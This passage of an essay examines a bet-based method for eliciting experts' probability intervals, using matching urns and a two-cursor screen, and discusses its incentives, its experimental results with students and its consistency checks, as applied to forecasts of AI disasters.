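After the fifth urn, her lower probability must be between 1% and 3% and her upper probability between 17% and 22%. These limits form a box in the triangle around the point the researcher is looking for. Each new urn that she prefers in both choices, or rejects in both, can shrink the box. If she prefers an urn in one choice and rejects it in the other, the procedure searches along a line through the triangle, repeatedly halving the remaining stretch, until it finds an urn that she prefers in both choices or rejects in both.

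In the experiments, the search stopped once it had located the interval to within 0.15, or to within 0.05 if the person seemed to hold a single probability, and otherwise after 12 stages. A tolerance of 15 percentage points may be adequate for an interval of 30% to 80%. It is very loose for our expert, whose interval is only 18 points wide and for whom the difference between a lower probability of 2% and one of 10% is large. An elicitation on AI disasters would need a stricter stopping rule and more questions.

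The procedure deliberately favours precision. Until the person has accepted an urn in both choices or rejected one in both, the search moves towards urns with fully known contents. Any resulting error will tend to make her interval too narrow, which guards against the suspicion that the method creates the imprecision it reports. The bias is less welcome in policy work, because it would make an expert look surer than she is.

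The definition of the interval requires α to differ from ½, but the search requires α to be above ½, which Abdellaoui and colleagues take to be typical. If our expert's α were 0.3, she would value the bet on the disaster at 14.6% and the bet against it at 92.6%. Offered the urn with 5 red, 85 blue and 10 unknown balls, she would value red at 12% and blue at 92%, and would reject both. We would conclude that her interval fits between 5% and 15%, when it extends beyond both ends, and we would continue the search among urns with even fewer unknown balls.

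### The two-cursor screen

The search only produces a suggestion. The person then sees the bet on the event on one side of a screen and an urn on the other. A scrollbar below them has a red cursor that sets the minimum number of red balls and a blue cursor that sets the minimum number of blue balls. The computer has filled in her preferences from the search, and lines beside the scrollbar show which bet it infers she prefers at each setting.

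When she moves the red cursor, the blue one doesn't move, so she goes through the red list one ball at a time. If she disagrees with the suggested choice at some setting, she clicks on the bet she prefers, and the computer moves the switch point. She then does the same with the blue cursor. She can continue only after moving both cursors and confirming all the choices.

If the search has found our expert's urn, the red cursor is at 2 and the blue one at 80. When she moves the red cursor up to 3, red is worth 6.4% to her, and she prefers it to the bet on the disaster. At 1, red is worth 4.8%, and she prefers the bet on the disaster. Her preference switches similarly on the blue list, where blue is worth 84.4% with 81 guaranteed blue balls and 82.8% with 79, compared with 83.6% for the bet against the disaster.

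The scrollbar moves in steps of one ball in 100, which is still too coarse for many forecasts about AI. An expert who puts the probability of a disaster between 0.1% and 0.8% could not enter her interval. An urn of 10,000 balls would let her enter it, but it is unclear how well people can compare a bet on AI with a bet on drawing red from an urn with 10 guaranteed red balls in 10,000.

Because each cursor sets the fixed number for the other list, a person who makes a large correction to one may need to readjust the other. Suppose the search had wrongly placed the cursors at 4.5 red and 90 blue. Our expert would find nothing wrong on the red list. She would move the blue cursor to about 80.6, and the red list would then look wrong. If she were tired and did not go back to it, the researcher would record an interval of 4.5% to 19.4%.

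### The payment rule

Only the choices on the confirmed screen count for payment. In the experiments, the computer picked one of the person's screens at the end of a session, then a colour, and then one of the urns on that colour's list. The person received the option she had chosen in that row, either the bet on or against the event or the bet on the urn. If she had chosen the urn, she built it herself by counting out the guaranteed red and blue balls and taking the others from urns prepared in advance, whose contents she did not know. One draw from the new urn then decided whether she won.

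Abdellaoui and colleagues show that this rule is incentive compatible in the sense of weak dominance. If the person reports her matching probability interval, then in every row the computer could draw, she receives an option she likes at least as much as the one she gives up. No other report has this property. Suppose our expert instead reports 5% to 20%. The red list still has 80 guaranteed blue balls, but she now keeps the bet on the disaster in rows 3 and 4, although red is worth 6.4% and 7.2% to her and the disaster only 5.6%. If the computer draws either row, she gets the worse bet.

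An error on one list can also show up on the other. If she reports 4.5% to 10%, all her choices on the red list are right. But the blue list now has red fixed at 4.5%, and she keeps choosing the bet against the disaster until the urn has 90% guaranteed blue balls. At 85% blue, the urn would be worth 87.1% to her, but she would receive the bet, which is worth 83.6%.

The rule also works for a person with a single probability, who does best by reporting an interval of width zero. Like the payment rule for an ordinary choice list, it requires a known outcome. If our expert reports truthfully and the computer is equally likely to draw any row from either list, she has about a 70% chance of receiving a bet on or against the disaster.

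### Can a clever expert choose her own questions?

Weak dominance guarantees less here than in an ordinary choice list, where the rows are the same whatever the person answers, because her report also determines which urns appear. If she raises the minimum number of red balls, every urn on the blue list changes, and the share of rows in which she keeps a bet on or against the event may change too. The guarantee covers her choices within the lists she has created, but not whether other lists would have given her better choices overall.

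Our expert could exploit this by reporting that the disaster has no chance of happening. That report corresponds to an urn with 100 guaranteed blue balls, which leaves no room for red, so the red list shrinks to a single row. On the blue list, the payment rule gives her the bet against the disaster in every row below 100. If the computer is equally likely to draw any row and the steps are very small, she is almost certain to receive that bet, which is worth 83.6% to her. A truthful report of 2% to 20% gives her a mixture of options worth about 72.6%, or 11 percentage points less.

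Abdellaoui and colleagues reply that strategic answers would be easy to detect. In an appendix to their working paper, they calculated the best strategic answer for a grid of intervals and values of α. Apart from a few borderline cases in which α is exactly 0 or 1, the best answer was always 0%, 100% or the whole range from 0% to 100%. Someone who answered strategically would therefore give these answers repeatedly, and such patterns almost never appeared in their experiments. They also chose a single scrollbar with two cursors partly because it makes the opportunity to answer strategically hard to see, since the screen shows two cursors and two bets rather than a triangle of possible urns.

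The reply is persuasive if the computer draws from all the rows of both lists together, as the calculation assumes, but in the experiments it chose the colour first. If each colour had an even chance, reporting exactly 0% would no longer be attractive, because half of the draws would give our expert a bet on red from an urn with no red balls. Her best strategic answer would instead be about 0% to 96%, and for someone with the same interval and an α of 1 it would be 0% to 70%. Neither is one of the three telltale answers, and a researcher could mistake 0% to 70% for honest uncertainty. To rely on the test, a researcher should therefore draw from all the rows together.

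I also expect AI experts to be more likely to answer strategically than students who see the screen for an hour. Many of them know some game theory, and some would read the paper first. To detect this, the researcher could ask an expert about several unrelated events, since strategic answers would vary much less than her evidence does. With a €20 prize, as in the experiments, an expert who cares about the published result has little reason to distort it to raise her chance of winning by 11 percentage points.

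As with ordinary lists, the guarantee may also fail if she considers the whole random draw in advance and uses bets on the disaster to offset bets against it.

### What the method assumes about her choices

The method assumes that a person values any bet only by its lower and upper chances of winning, and that she uses the same rule for events and urns. That rule need not be exactly the α-maxmin formula. If an urn has the same lower and upper chances as her belief about the event, she must value the two bets equally. Her true interval is therefore always a matching probability interval, though this does not rule out that another urn could match as well.

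The rule must also respond to the lower chance of winning. If our expert cared only about the best case, so that her α was 0, she would not mind whether the urn had 2 or 10 guaranteed red balls, and the red list would have no definite switch point. Abdellaoui and colleagues say there is basically no evidence that anyone chooses this way.

If a person does not take chances at face value, the distortion affects the urn and the event alike, as it does with lotteries, so her own interval still gives a match. Abdellaoui and colleagues show that the match stays unique if the distortion is linear except at 0% and 100%, a common simplification. They also examined a curved distortion, using figures from earlier research on bets about temperatures in Paris. It usually gave one match and never more than two, and one of the two was always near the edge of the triangle. Small probabilities are also near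 the edge, so a second match could matter for AI disasters. But with those figures and an α of 0.8, our expert's interval of 2% to 20% has only one match.

The method also works for a person who narrows her interval before she bets. Our expert might ignore the most extreme probabilities in her interval of 2% to 20% and bet as if it were 5% to 17%. If she narrows the urn's interval in the same way, she will still match the disaster with the urn of 2 red, 80 blue and 18 unknown balls, and the researcher will recover her original interval. The method also works for a person who chooses the bet that minimizes her largest possible regret, provided that she sees the event and the urn as unrelated.

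All these theories assume that she can always rank two bets. If she cannot decide between betting on the disaster and betting on red for a whole range of urns, she has no single switch point, but she will still have to choose one on the screen. Some people in Halevy and colleagues' experiment seemed similarly unable to decide about shapes.

Hill's proof also requires that a person who prefers known odds to both the bet on an event and the bet against it does not prefer a completely unknown urn to both of those bets. Holding both preferences would be inconsistent, because the first suggests that she dislikes unknown odds and the second that she likes them.

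### Does an expert bet on her own field as she bets on urns?

The strongest assumption is that the same α applies to urns and to events. Hill treats this as a modelling choice and compares it to the usual assumption that money has the same value to a person whether she wins it in a lottery or in a bet on an uncertain event. If α is a general taste for or against unknown odds, it should not depend on where those odds come from.

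The assumption is easy to accept for money, since €20 buys the same things however the expert won it, but harder to accept for her attitude to unknown odds. She has spent years studying AI and may enjoy betting on her own judgement, which she cannot do with an urn. She may also suspect that the researcher filled the unknown part of the urn with balls of the wrong colour. In either case she would be more averse to the urn's unknown odds than to those of the disaster.

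Suppose her α is 0.7 for AI and 0.8 for urns. The matching urn then has at least 5 red and 83 blue balls, and the researcher reads her interval as 5% to 17%. An expert with the opposite attitude might worry that losing a bet in her own field would embarrass her. If her α were 0.85 for AI and 0.8 for urns, the method would give 0.5% to 21.5%. The midpoint is still 11% in both cases, but the measured width equals the true width multiplied by

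(2α for the event − 1) / (2α for the urn − 1).

The error is worst if she likes unknown odds in her own field but dislikes them in urns. With an α of 0.45 for AI and 0.8 for urns, she would rather bet on the disaster than on drawing red from an urn with exactly 11 red and 89 blue balls, and she would also rather bet against the disaster than on drawing blue. No urn would match both bets. The search would keep moving towards fully known urns and would probably end by recording a single probability of about 11%, even though her interval is 2% to 20%.

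I find a shared α plausible for people betting on events they have no special stake in, such as the temperature in a foreign city. It is much less plausible for AI researchers whose reputation, income or employer depends on the subject. For them, the midpoint of the measured interval is more trustworthy than its width. The ends of the interval depend on both, and a small error in the width can change a low lower probability severalfold. The three answers above give lower probabilities of 0.5%, 5% and 11%, when the expert's true figure is 2%.

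## How did the method perform when people used it?

Abdellaoui and colleagues tested the two-cursor screen on 233 students in the Paris area. In one experiment, 101 students bet on the colour of the next chip drawn from a bag. In another, 80 students bet on winter temperatures in Paris and Sydney. The other 52, at a business school, bet on candidates' marks in two of its entrance exams. Each student received €10 for taking part and could win another €20 on one bet.

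Each student had an individual session of about an hour, which began with a video, comprehension questions and a practice task. Another 19 people in the chip experiment (about one in six of those who came) and 12 in the temperature experiment (about one in eight) failed the comprehension questions and left with only a flat payment. Everyone at the business school passed, so I expect most AI researchers would too.

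### Bags of chips

Abdellaoui and colleagues reported two experiments in their 2021 working paper and later added one with colored chips. The chip experiment is the best test of the method because the researchers knew exactly what evidence each student had. Each bag held 100 green and yellow chips in unknown proportions. The students saw only the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws, with the chip returned to the bag each time. Green chips made up half of the draws from some bags and a quarter from others.

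The intervals became much narrower as the evidence grew. After 4 draws, the median width was 64 percentage points for the half-green bags and 48 for the quarter-green ones. After 100 draws, it was 10 points for both. Each student bet on two bags with the same share of green, one with 4 earlier draws and one with 100. The interval was wider after 4 draws for 49 of the 51 students with half-green bags and 45 of the 50 with quarter-green bags.

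The researchers also compared the intervals with the answer of an ideal Bayesian, who starts by treating every mixture of chips as equally likely and then updates on the draws. After one green chip in 4 draws, the Bayesian answer is about a 33% chance that the next chip is green. After 25 in 100, it is about 25%. The students' intervals contained the Bayesian answer 80% of the time, and the rest missed it by less than 6 percentage points on average.

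That test is lenient, since a student could always pass it by answering "0% to 100%". For the half-green bags, the Bayesian answer is always 50%, and at least half of the students centred their intervals there, so their intervals contained it whatever the width. About half of all the answers concerned these bags. If all of those intervals contained 50%, the success rate for the quarter-green bags was only about 60%.

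The answers for the bag with 5 green chips in 20 draws suggest that students made too little use of the evidence. The median lower probability of green was 18% and the median upper probability was 62%. But if 62% of the chips were green, fewer than one in a thousand sets of 20 draws would contain so few green ones. The median midpoint was 46%, far above the Bayesian answer of 27%. The median midpoint fell to 25% only for the bag with 100 draws.

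### Temperatures and exam marks

In the other two experiments, the students bet on existing facts that they did not know. Each student started by choosing a number, which determined a day in the previous winter or an exam candidate. The student then bet on whether that day's minimum temperature, or that candidate's mark, was at or below some threshold. At the end, a spreadsheet showed which day or candidate the student had picked.

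The exam students gave intervals for a maths paper and for a "contraction", a summary of a literary or philosophical text. Candidates consider the contraction's marking harder to predict. The median student's intervals were 9 points wide on average for maths and 14 for the contraction, and 35 of the 52 students gave wider intervals for the contraction. Such a difference would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.0016).

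Part of the difference could have come from the questions, because many of the maths probabilities were close to zero, where an interval has little room to be wide. But the difference remains for events of similar likelihood. The average interval was 14 percentage points wide for a maths mark of 15 or less and 18 for a contraction mark of 12 or less, and both were centred a little below 50%.

The evidence from the two cities is weaker. The Paris students should have known less about Sydney's weather, and the median student's average interval was 28 points wide for Sydney and 23 for Paris. But only 45 of the 80 students had wider intervals for Sydney, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

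Almost every student's intervals had a positive average width: 99 of 101 in the chip experiment, 79 of 80 in the temperature experiment and all 52 in the exam experiment. This is weak evidence of inexact beliefs, because a student with exact beliefs who misplaced one cursor by a single ball would also have a positive average. In the chip experiment, 74 of the 101 students gave an interval rather than a single probability for every bag, which is stronger evidence.

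The search that precedes the two-cursor screen could have created some of this width, because it stopped before locating each interval exactly. Abdellaoui and colleagues repeated the analysis with a width of zero wherever the search might have ended at a single probability and the student had not changed its suggestion. The average width in the chip experiment fell only from 36 to 35 points. The students also changed about two-thirds of the computer's suggestions for the chips and about 60% for the exams. In the exam experiment, 68 of these changes turned a single probability into an interval and 9 did the opposite.

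The exam results also count against calculating intervals from the ambiguity indices, a shortcut that assumes every uncertain event has an interval of the same width. The widths differed between events for both exams. The temperature data showed no such difference, so the assumption may be reasonable for some subjects.

### Events that were rarer than the students thought

Some of the events turned out to be rare, although none of the experiments set out to test small probabilities. Abdellaoui and colleagues chose the exam thresholds to suit the contraction marks, and few candidates had maths marks as low as those thresholds. The table compares the actual frequency of four events with the students' median lower and upper probabilities.

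| Event | Actual frequency | Median lower probability | Median upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris minimum of −2°C or below | about 10% | 29% | 55% |
| Contraction mark of 7 or less | 3% | 11% | 20% |
| Maths mark of 12 or less | 2% | 20% | 32% |
| Maths mark of 7 or less | 0% | 4% | 8% |

For a maths mark of 12 or less, at least three-quarters of the students, all of whom had taken the exam, set the lower end of their probability interval at 14% or more. The actual frequency was 2%. The method asks for beliefs, so the students may have accurately reported mistaken beliefs. That seems likely for maths, where they overestimated the share of low marks at every threshold, as if they thought other candidates had done worse than those candidates actually did.

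But the Paris answers were too close to the middle of the scale for both likely and unlikely events. The minimum temperature was 8°C or below on about 90% of days, but the students' median interval was 59% to 85%. They may have thought the weather more variable than it is, or they may have avoided the ends of the scale. If the screen itself draws people towards the middle, the effect on AI forecasts would be serious. An expert who believed that the chance of a disaster was at least 2% might end up with an interval that starts at 10% or higher.

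### The measured α

The temperature experiment also gave the researchers an estimate of α. After giving their intervals, the students worked through ordinary choice lists for the Paris events and their opposites. With m for the matching probability, and L and U for the measured ends of the interval, the α-maxmin formula gives

α = (U − m) / (U − L).

The median α was 0.80, the value our expert has had in the examples so far. A statistical model of the same data gave an average of 0.81. The search needs an α above ½, and more than three quarters of the students had one.

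The estimate cannot show whether people have the same α for events and for urns. L and U come from the urn that matches the event, and the student finds a bet on red from that urn as attractive as a lottery with chance m of winning. The formula therefore gives her α for the urn, even if her α for the weather is different.

Suppose again that our expert's α is 0.7 for AI and 0.8 for urns. Her matching probability for the disaster is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 7.4%, and the researcher measures her interval as 5% to 17%. The formula gives (17 − 7.4) / 12 = 0.8. The researcher could not tell from this result that the measured interval is 6 points too narrow.

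The ambiguity indices give an α of 0.82 for the same students, which Abdellaoui and colleagues find reassuring. But they took one of the two indices from the widths their method had measured, and the other from the same matching probabilities. The two estimates of α therefore rest on the same answers and should be close even if the widths are wrong.

### Elicited and stated intervals

The chip students also stated intervals for the three bags they had not bet on, by moving two cursors on a slider to show their lower and upper probabilities of green. Each bag therefore has bet-based intervals from one group of students and stated intervals from the other. The table gives the median widths in percentage points.

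| Earlier draws | Share of green | From bets | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48 | 50 |
| 4 | 50% | 64 | 50 |
| 20 | 25% | 33 | 50 |
| 20 | 50% | 48 | 50 |
| 100 | 25% | 10 | 27 |
| 100 | 50% | 10 | 50 |

Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that the two methods give roughly similar results in aggregate, but stated intervals may be too wide when people have a lot of information. The difference in width was statistically significant only for the bags with 100 draws. I think the results in the table are worse for stated intervals than that conclusion implies. The median stated width was 50 points for five of the six bags, so the agreement for the bags with little evidence may be partly a coincidence.

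Some of the stated answers contradicted what the students had seen. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that, for every bag, at least a quarter of the stated upper probabilities were 100%. But the students had seen yellow chips drawn from every bag and put back, so no bag could be entirely green. A student who moved one cursor to 50% and left the other at the end of the scale would give an interval exactly 50 points wide, which might explain why this width was so common. The students also had no money at stake on this task. Experts who took the question seriously might do better, so the experiment may make stated intervals look worse than they would be with expert panels.

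After each interval, the students gave a single probability for the same bag. For the bags they had bet on, 77% of these probabilities lay inside the interval from the bets, and on average they were 5 points below its midpoint. A researcher who asked only for single probabilities would have come fairly close to the middle of most intervals but learned nothing about their width.

Researchers who study expert judgement need to know whether a person's stated interval is right. The rank correlation between students' average interval widths in the two tasks was only 0.23, so ranks in one task account for about 5% of the variation in ranks in the other. The true relationship may be stronger, because the tasks used different bags and each average covers only three answers. But no student answered both ways about the same bag, so the experiment cannot show how far a person's stated interval is from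 the one her bets imply.

The averages of stated and true intervals can agree even when every individual answer is wrong. Suppose our expert's true interval is 2% to 20% and a colleague's is 8% to 10%. Our expert states 10% to 12% to sound sure of herself, and her colleague states 0% to 18% to sound modest. The average midpoint is 10% and the average width is 10 points for both the true and the stated intervals. A survey of the profession would get the same averages from either set, but a government that consulted only our expert would think she had almost no doubt about the risk. Abdellaoui and colleagues accept that agreement in aggregate is "less relevant" when researchers interview a small number of experts at length.

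### From students to AI specialists

A limited search found no replication of these experiments and no use of the method by other researchers, so there may be no evidence yet on how AI specialists would handle it. Mixing bets also provide evidence that people have imprecise beliefs. In *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019), participants seemed to find the odds for a stock index almost as unclear as those for an Ellsberg urn.

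The method should also be practical to use with AI researchers. They are at least as used to probabilities as business students, who each gave ten intervals in a session of about an hour. An expert could therefore answer about ten questions in one session, or fewer if she wanted time to think about each one.

The finding that intervals narrow with evidence is harder to apply. The students could count the earlier draws, and everyone agreed that 100 draws were better evidence than 4, but AI specialists disagree about what counts as evidence of a future disaster. If a model deceives its users in a laboratory test, one expert may see an early case of the danger, while another may think the test shows little about systems in ordinary use. We cannot learn from the chip experiment whether the second expert's interval should be wider than the first's.

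The students also had little reason to prefer one published answer to another, and they knew that each bet would pay out at the end of the session, unlike a bet on an AI disaster before 2100. Abdellaoui and colleagues note that decision analysts often ask experts to choose between bets without paying them, and suggest that their method could also work without payment, but none of the three experiments tried this. The only unpaid intervals were the stated ones, and they responded much less to evidence. Choosing between bets might make people think harder even without payment, but a researcher would have to test this by giving paid and unpaid versions of the same task to different people.

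### Very small probabilities

The screen only allows steps of one ball in 100, which is too coarse for AI researchers who put the chance of extinction well below 1%. A researcher who thinks the risk is one in a thousand and one who thinks it is one in a million would both have to choose between 0 and 1 guaranteed red balls.

An urn of a million balls could represent both answers. A slider that doubled the number of red balls at each step would go from one ball to the whole urn in only about 20 steps. But the students in the experiments counted out the guaranteed balls themselves, which would be impractical with a million. A computer would have to simulate the urn, and the expert would have to trust the programmer not to fill the unknown part with losing balls.

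She would also need to distinguish between very similar chances of winning. Suppose her upper probability is 1% and her α is 0.8. If her lower probability is one in a million, she values the bet on the disaster the same as a 0.20% chance of winning. If it is one in a thousand, she values the bet the same as a 0.28% chance. The researcher could tell these two beliefs apart only if the expert noticed a difference of about 0.08 percentage points.

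The payment would give an expert almost no reason to report a very low probability carefully. Suppose her single probability is one in a million, but she carelessly reports one in a thousand. With a prize of €20, the mistake costs her at most 2 cents in expected winnings, and only if the computer draws a row between the two values. With an evenly spaced red list, that would happen about once in a thousand draws. The researcher could make the computer draw those rows more often, but raising the largest possible loss to €1 would take a prize of €1,000.

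The researcher could also keep the urn of 100 balls and pay the prize only if three draws in a row are red, with the ball put back after each draw. If the urn has at least 1 red and at least 90 blue balls, the chance of three reds is between one in a million and one in a thousand. The theory behind the matching urn still applies, because the bet has a known lower and upper chance of winning. But the expert would have to see that three draws with a 10% chance each give a combined chance of one in a thousand, and many people misjudge chances that come in stages. The researcher could show her the combined odds, but she would again have to compare chances such as one in a thousand and one in a million, with little experience of either.

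## Which checks show that an expert's intervals are consistent?

An expert comparing chances of one in a thousand and one in a million will sometimes make mistakes. If the question is about an AI disaster before 2100, the outcome won't be known in time to reveal them, but a researcher can still look for answers that contradict one another. A contradiction may come from a slip, such as clicking the wrong button, or from noise, meaning that the expert's answers vary around a stable belief. She may also have misunderstood the task or hold inconsistent beliefs. Checks range from the simplest, which need only one list of choices, to the most demanding, which need intervals for a whole set of outcomes.

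### Within one list

Our expert values the bet on the disaster as much as a lottery with a 5.6% chance of winning. If she is given a list of lotteries whose chances rise in steps of one percentage point, she should choose the bet over each lottery up to 5%, and the lottery from 6% onwards.

| Rule | Passes | Fails | Likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single switch | The bet up to 5%, the lottery from 6% | The lottery at 4%, the bet at 5% and 6%, the lottery from 7% | Noise |
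| No dominated choice | A certain prize rather than the bet | The bet rather than a certain prize | Misunderstanding |
| Lower probability not above the upper | 2% to 20% | 20% to 2% | A slip |
| Same answer on repetition | 2% to 20%, then 3% to 18% | 2% to 20%, then 10% to 45% | Noise, or a change of mind |

Someone who prefers a 4% lottery to the bet, and the bet to a 6% lottery, would have to prefer a 4% chance of the prize to a 6% chance. But Halevy and colleagues cite evidence from Chew and colleagues (2022) that some people switch several times on purpose, to choose at random. An expert who cannot rank the bet against lotteries between 2% and 20% might do the same. Extra switches within that range would fit her interval, but an extra switch at 60% would suggest she had misread the screen.

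The two-cursor screen prevents two of these mistakes. An expert cannot switch more than once with the same cursor, because each cursor sets only one switch point. She also cannot set a lower probability above the upper one, because the guaranteed red and blue balls must fit in an urn of 100, which rules out, for example, 15 red and 90 blue. To find out whether an expert would make these mistakes, a researcher has to ask about one row at a time or let her type in her bounds.

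For the repetition check, the researcher should hide the expert's earlier answer and leave some time between attempts. The tolerance has to be small for low probabilities, because a lower probability that moves from 2% to 6% has tripled. Halevy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who faced the same choice repeatedly changed their answers more often when the options were hard to compare, so we should expect answers to vary more for AI disasters than for coloured chips. In the three experiments with the two-cursor screen, no student repeated the whole procedure for the same event, so we do not know how stable the intervals are.

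### An event and its opposite

If our expert gives an interval of 2% to 20% for the disaster, the complement rule requires 80% to 98% for no disaster. If she gives 70% to 90% instead, she may have considered different scenarios in the two questions, which would make her beliefs inconsistent. Or she may have read "no such disaster" as "AI goes well" and left out futures in which AI systems kill 100 million people but not a billion. The researcher can ask her which it was. The two questions need separate screens, because on a single two-cursor screen both intervals come from the same urn and so always satisfy the rule.

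If the researcher has also collected an ordinary matching probability, it must lie inside the interval. Otherwise, the α implied by the two answers falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Our expert passes this check because her matching probability of 5.6% implies an α of 0.8. If she had switched at 1.5%, her α would have been 1.03, which is impossible.

This contradiction doesn't depend on the α-maxmin formula. She found a bet on the disaster as attractive as a bet on drawing red from an urn with at least 2 red balls in 100, so it cannot be worth only a 1.5% chance to her. A gap of half a percentage point could easily be noise, but a matching probability of 25%, which gives an α of −0.28, more likely means she misunderstood one of the tasks.

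A matching probability for no disaster allows a stricter check. Write m for a matching probability, and L and U for the ends of her interval for the disaster. Under the α-maxmin formula, whatever the value of α,

m(disaster) − m(no disaster) = L + U − 1.

Our expert's matching probabilities are 5.6% and 83.6%, and both sides of the equation equal −0.78. If her second answer had been 93%, the two lists would give a midpoint of 6.3% for her interval, while the urn gives 11%. The simpler check would have missed this inconsistency, because her two answers imply weights of 0.8 and 0.28, which are both possible on their own.

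### Later dates and broader outcomes

When one event includes another, both ends of the broader event's interval must be at least as high as those of the narrower event's. A disaster by 2035 is also a disaster by 2050, so an interval of 0.5% to 6% for 2035 is consistent with one of 1% to 12% for 2050.

Suppose our expert instead gives 3% to 10% by 2035 and keeps 1% to 12% by 2050. These intervals are inconsistent, because any disaster that happens by 2035 has also happened by 2050. A committee member who gives 1% by 2050 cannot give 3% by 2035, so the lower probability must not fall as the date gets later. This mistake is easy to make, and an expert who makes it has probably widened the interval in both directions because the date is further away.

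The same rule applies to severity. If our expert gives 2% to 20% for a disaster with at least a billion deaths, she could give 5% to 35% for one with at least a million, but not 0.1% to 25% for human extinction from AI by the same date. Extinction would involve at least a billion deaths, so its upper probability cannot exceed 20%. She may have forgotten the date in the extinction question, or counted a permanent loss of human control as extinction. If she confirms that she read both questions correctly, her beliefs are inconsistent.

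### Sure loss and incoherence

If exactly one of a set of outcomes will happen, their lower probabilities must add up to at most 100%, and their upper probabilities to at least 100%. Our expert's intervals are 1% to 12% for a disaster before 2050, 1% to 10% for one between 2050 and 2100, and 80% to 98% for no disaster before 2100. The lower probabilities add up to 82% and the upper ones to 120%, so her intervals pass this check.

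Peter Walley treated the ends of an interval as buying and selling prices. He distinguished answers that guarantee a loss from answers that are incoherent but do not guarantee one.

| Outcome | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 20% to 40% | 20% to 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 2035 to 2049 | 20% to 50% | 20% to 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 2050 or later, or never | 30% to 60% | 30% to 80% | 30% to 50% |
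| Sum of lower probabilities | 70% | 70% | 110% |
| Sum of upper probabilities | 150% | 170% | 170% |

Expert C will pay 40 cents, 40 cents and 30 cents for three tickets that each pay $1 if their outcome happens. She spends $1.10 and gets back exactly $1, so she loses 10 cents whatever AI systems do, which is called a sure loss. An expert whose upper probabilities added up to 90% would also lose 10 cents, since she would sell all three tickets for 90 cents and then have to pay out $1.

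Expert B passes both sum rules, and nobody can make her lose money for certain. But her 80% for the last outcome conflicts with her other answers. A committee member who gave it 80% would have only 20% left for the two earlier periods, and Expert B's lower probabilities for those periods require at least 40%. Her prices show the same conflict. Buying the first two tickets costs her 40 cents and pays $1 unless the last outcome happens, which has the same result as selling the last ticket for 60 cents. She is willing to buy the first two tickets but says she is unwilling to sell the last one at that price.

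Expert A is coherent because some committee member could hold each end of each of her intervals. For a full set of exclusive outcomes, coherence requires two conditions to hold for every outcome:

its upper probability + the lower probabilities of the others ≤ 100%

its lower probability + the upper probabilities of the others ≥ 100%.

Expert B fails the first condition for the last outcome, where the sum is 80% + 20% + 20% = 120%.

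The distinction affects what a researcher can do with an answer. If B cannot be reached again, the researcher can lower her 80% to 60% using only commitments she has already made. C's answer cannot be corrected this way, because no single set of probabilities fits her lower bounds, and somebody has to decide which of them is wrong. Even the correction to B's answer is a guess about what she meant, because she may be confident about the 80% and have set the two lower probabilities of 20% without much thought.

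An expert's intervals for different dates can be incoherent with or without exposing her to a sure loss. If she gives a disaster a 3% to 10% chance by 2035 and a 1% to 12% chance by 2050, her intervals are incoherent but don't guarantee a loss. If she instead gives 15% to 25% by 2035 and 1% to 12% by 2050, she would pay 15 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the disaster comes by 2035, and sell a similar ticket for 2050 for 12 cents. She would lose 3 cents if the disaster came by 2035 or did not come by 2050, and $1.03 if it came in between.

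### How people did

The students who bet on temperatures and exam marks faced nested events, because a day at or below 2°C is also at or below 5°C. Abdellaoui and colleagues measured how well each student's answers followed this order with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of events. It is 1 if all pairs are in the right order, 0 if there is no association and −1 if all are reversed. Four temperatures make six pairs, so one reversed pair gives 0.67 if there are no ties. The table shows the median student's correlation for each end of the interval.

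| Subject | Lower probabilities | Upper probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney temperatures | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Paris temperatures | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Contraction marks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maths marks | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Sydney results are poor, with at least a quarter of the students having more pairs of lower probabilities in the wrong order than in the right one. The urns do not seem to be the main cause, since medians for the same students were only about 0.7 with ordinary choice lists for Paris. Abdellaoui and colleagues regard unfamiliar weather as harder to judge than local weather, and suggest that mistakes became more frequent as the task became harder.

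Unlike the temperature students, the exam students could see all five of their intervals in a graph after each exam and change any of them. At least three quarters of the exam students ended with a perfect order at each end of the interval.

The final screen may explain much of this, but the experiment cannot show how much. The exam students came from a selective business school and had taken the exams themselves, and their events were easier to order. The median lower probability for maths rose from 4% at the lowest mark to 64% at the highest, while for Sydney it rose only from 26% to 39%, with a slight fall at the last step. When the true differences are that small, a little noise can reverse them. To isolate the screen's effect, researchers would have to show it to a random half of the participants.

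A looser check is whether a single probability given for the same event lies inside the interval, as it should if both answers come from the same beliefs. In the chip experiment, 77% of the single probabilities did, or 81% when answers below 10% are excluded. Abdellaoui and colleagues attribute those low answers to low effort, because the slider started at zero and every bag had shown at least a quarter green chips. About one answer in five still falls outside the interval, even though wide intervals make the check easy to pass.

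Another check is to count answers of exactly 0%, exactly 100% or the whole range from 0% to 100%, which are signs of strategic answering. Across the three experiments, students gave these answers for only 20 of about 1,460 intervals. Only one student gave them for more than half of the events, and nobody gave them for all. Seven of the 20 were about maths marks, and some of those may have been honest reports of 0%, since nobody had scored 7 or below. The rarity of these answers is good evidence against the crudest strategy, but not against subtler ones, such as reporting 0% to 70%.

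AI researchers also break the rule about dates. In the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 2,752 people answered questions about when AI systems would reach various milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 206 of them (about 7%) gave at least one answer in which a milestone became less likely as more time passed. These people also gave 117 other answers in which the three probabilities added up to 100%. They had probably divided 100% among the three dates, as if the dates were exclusive outcomes. A sentence of explanation might have prevented this misunderstanding.

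### Equivalent questions with different answers

An expert should also give the same interval however a question is worded. The AI Impacts surveys tested this on groups by randomly assigning researchers to different wordings. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large gap between their answers has to come from the wording.

Half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 received fixed years and gave a probability for each. The other half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each one. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve of probability over time. The point at which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 34 years away in the fixed-year answers and 17 years away in the fixed-probability answers.

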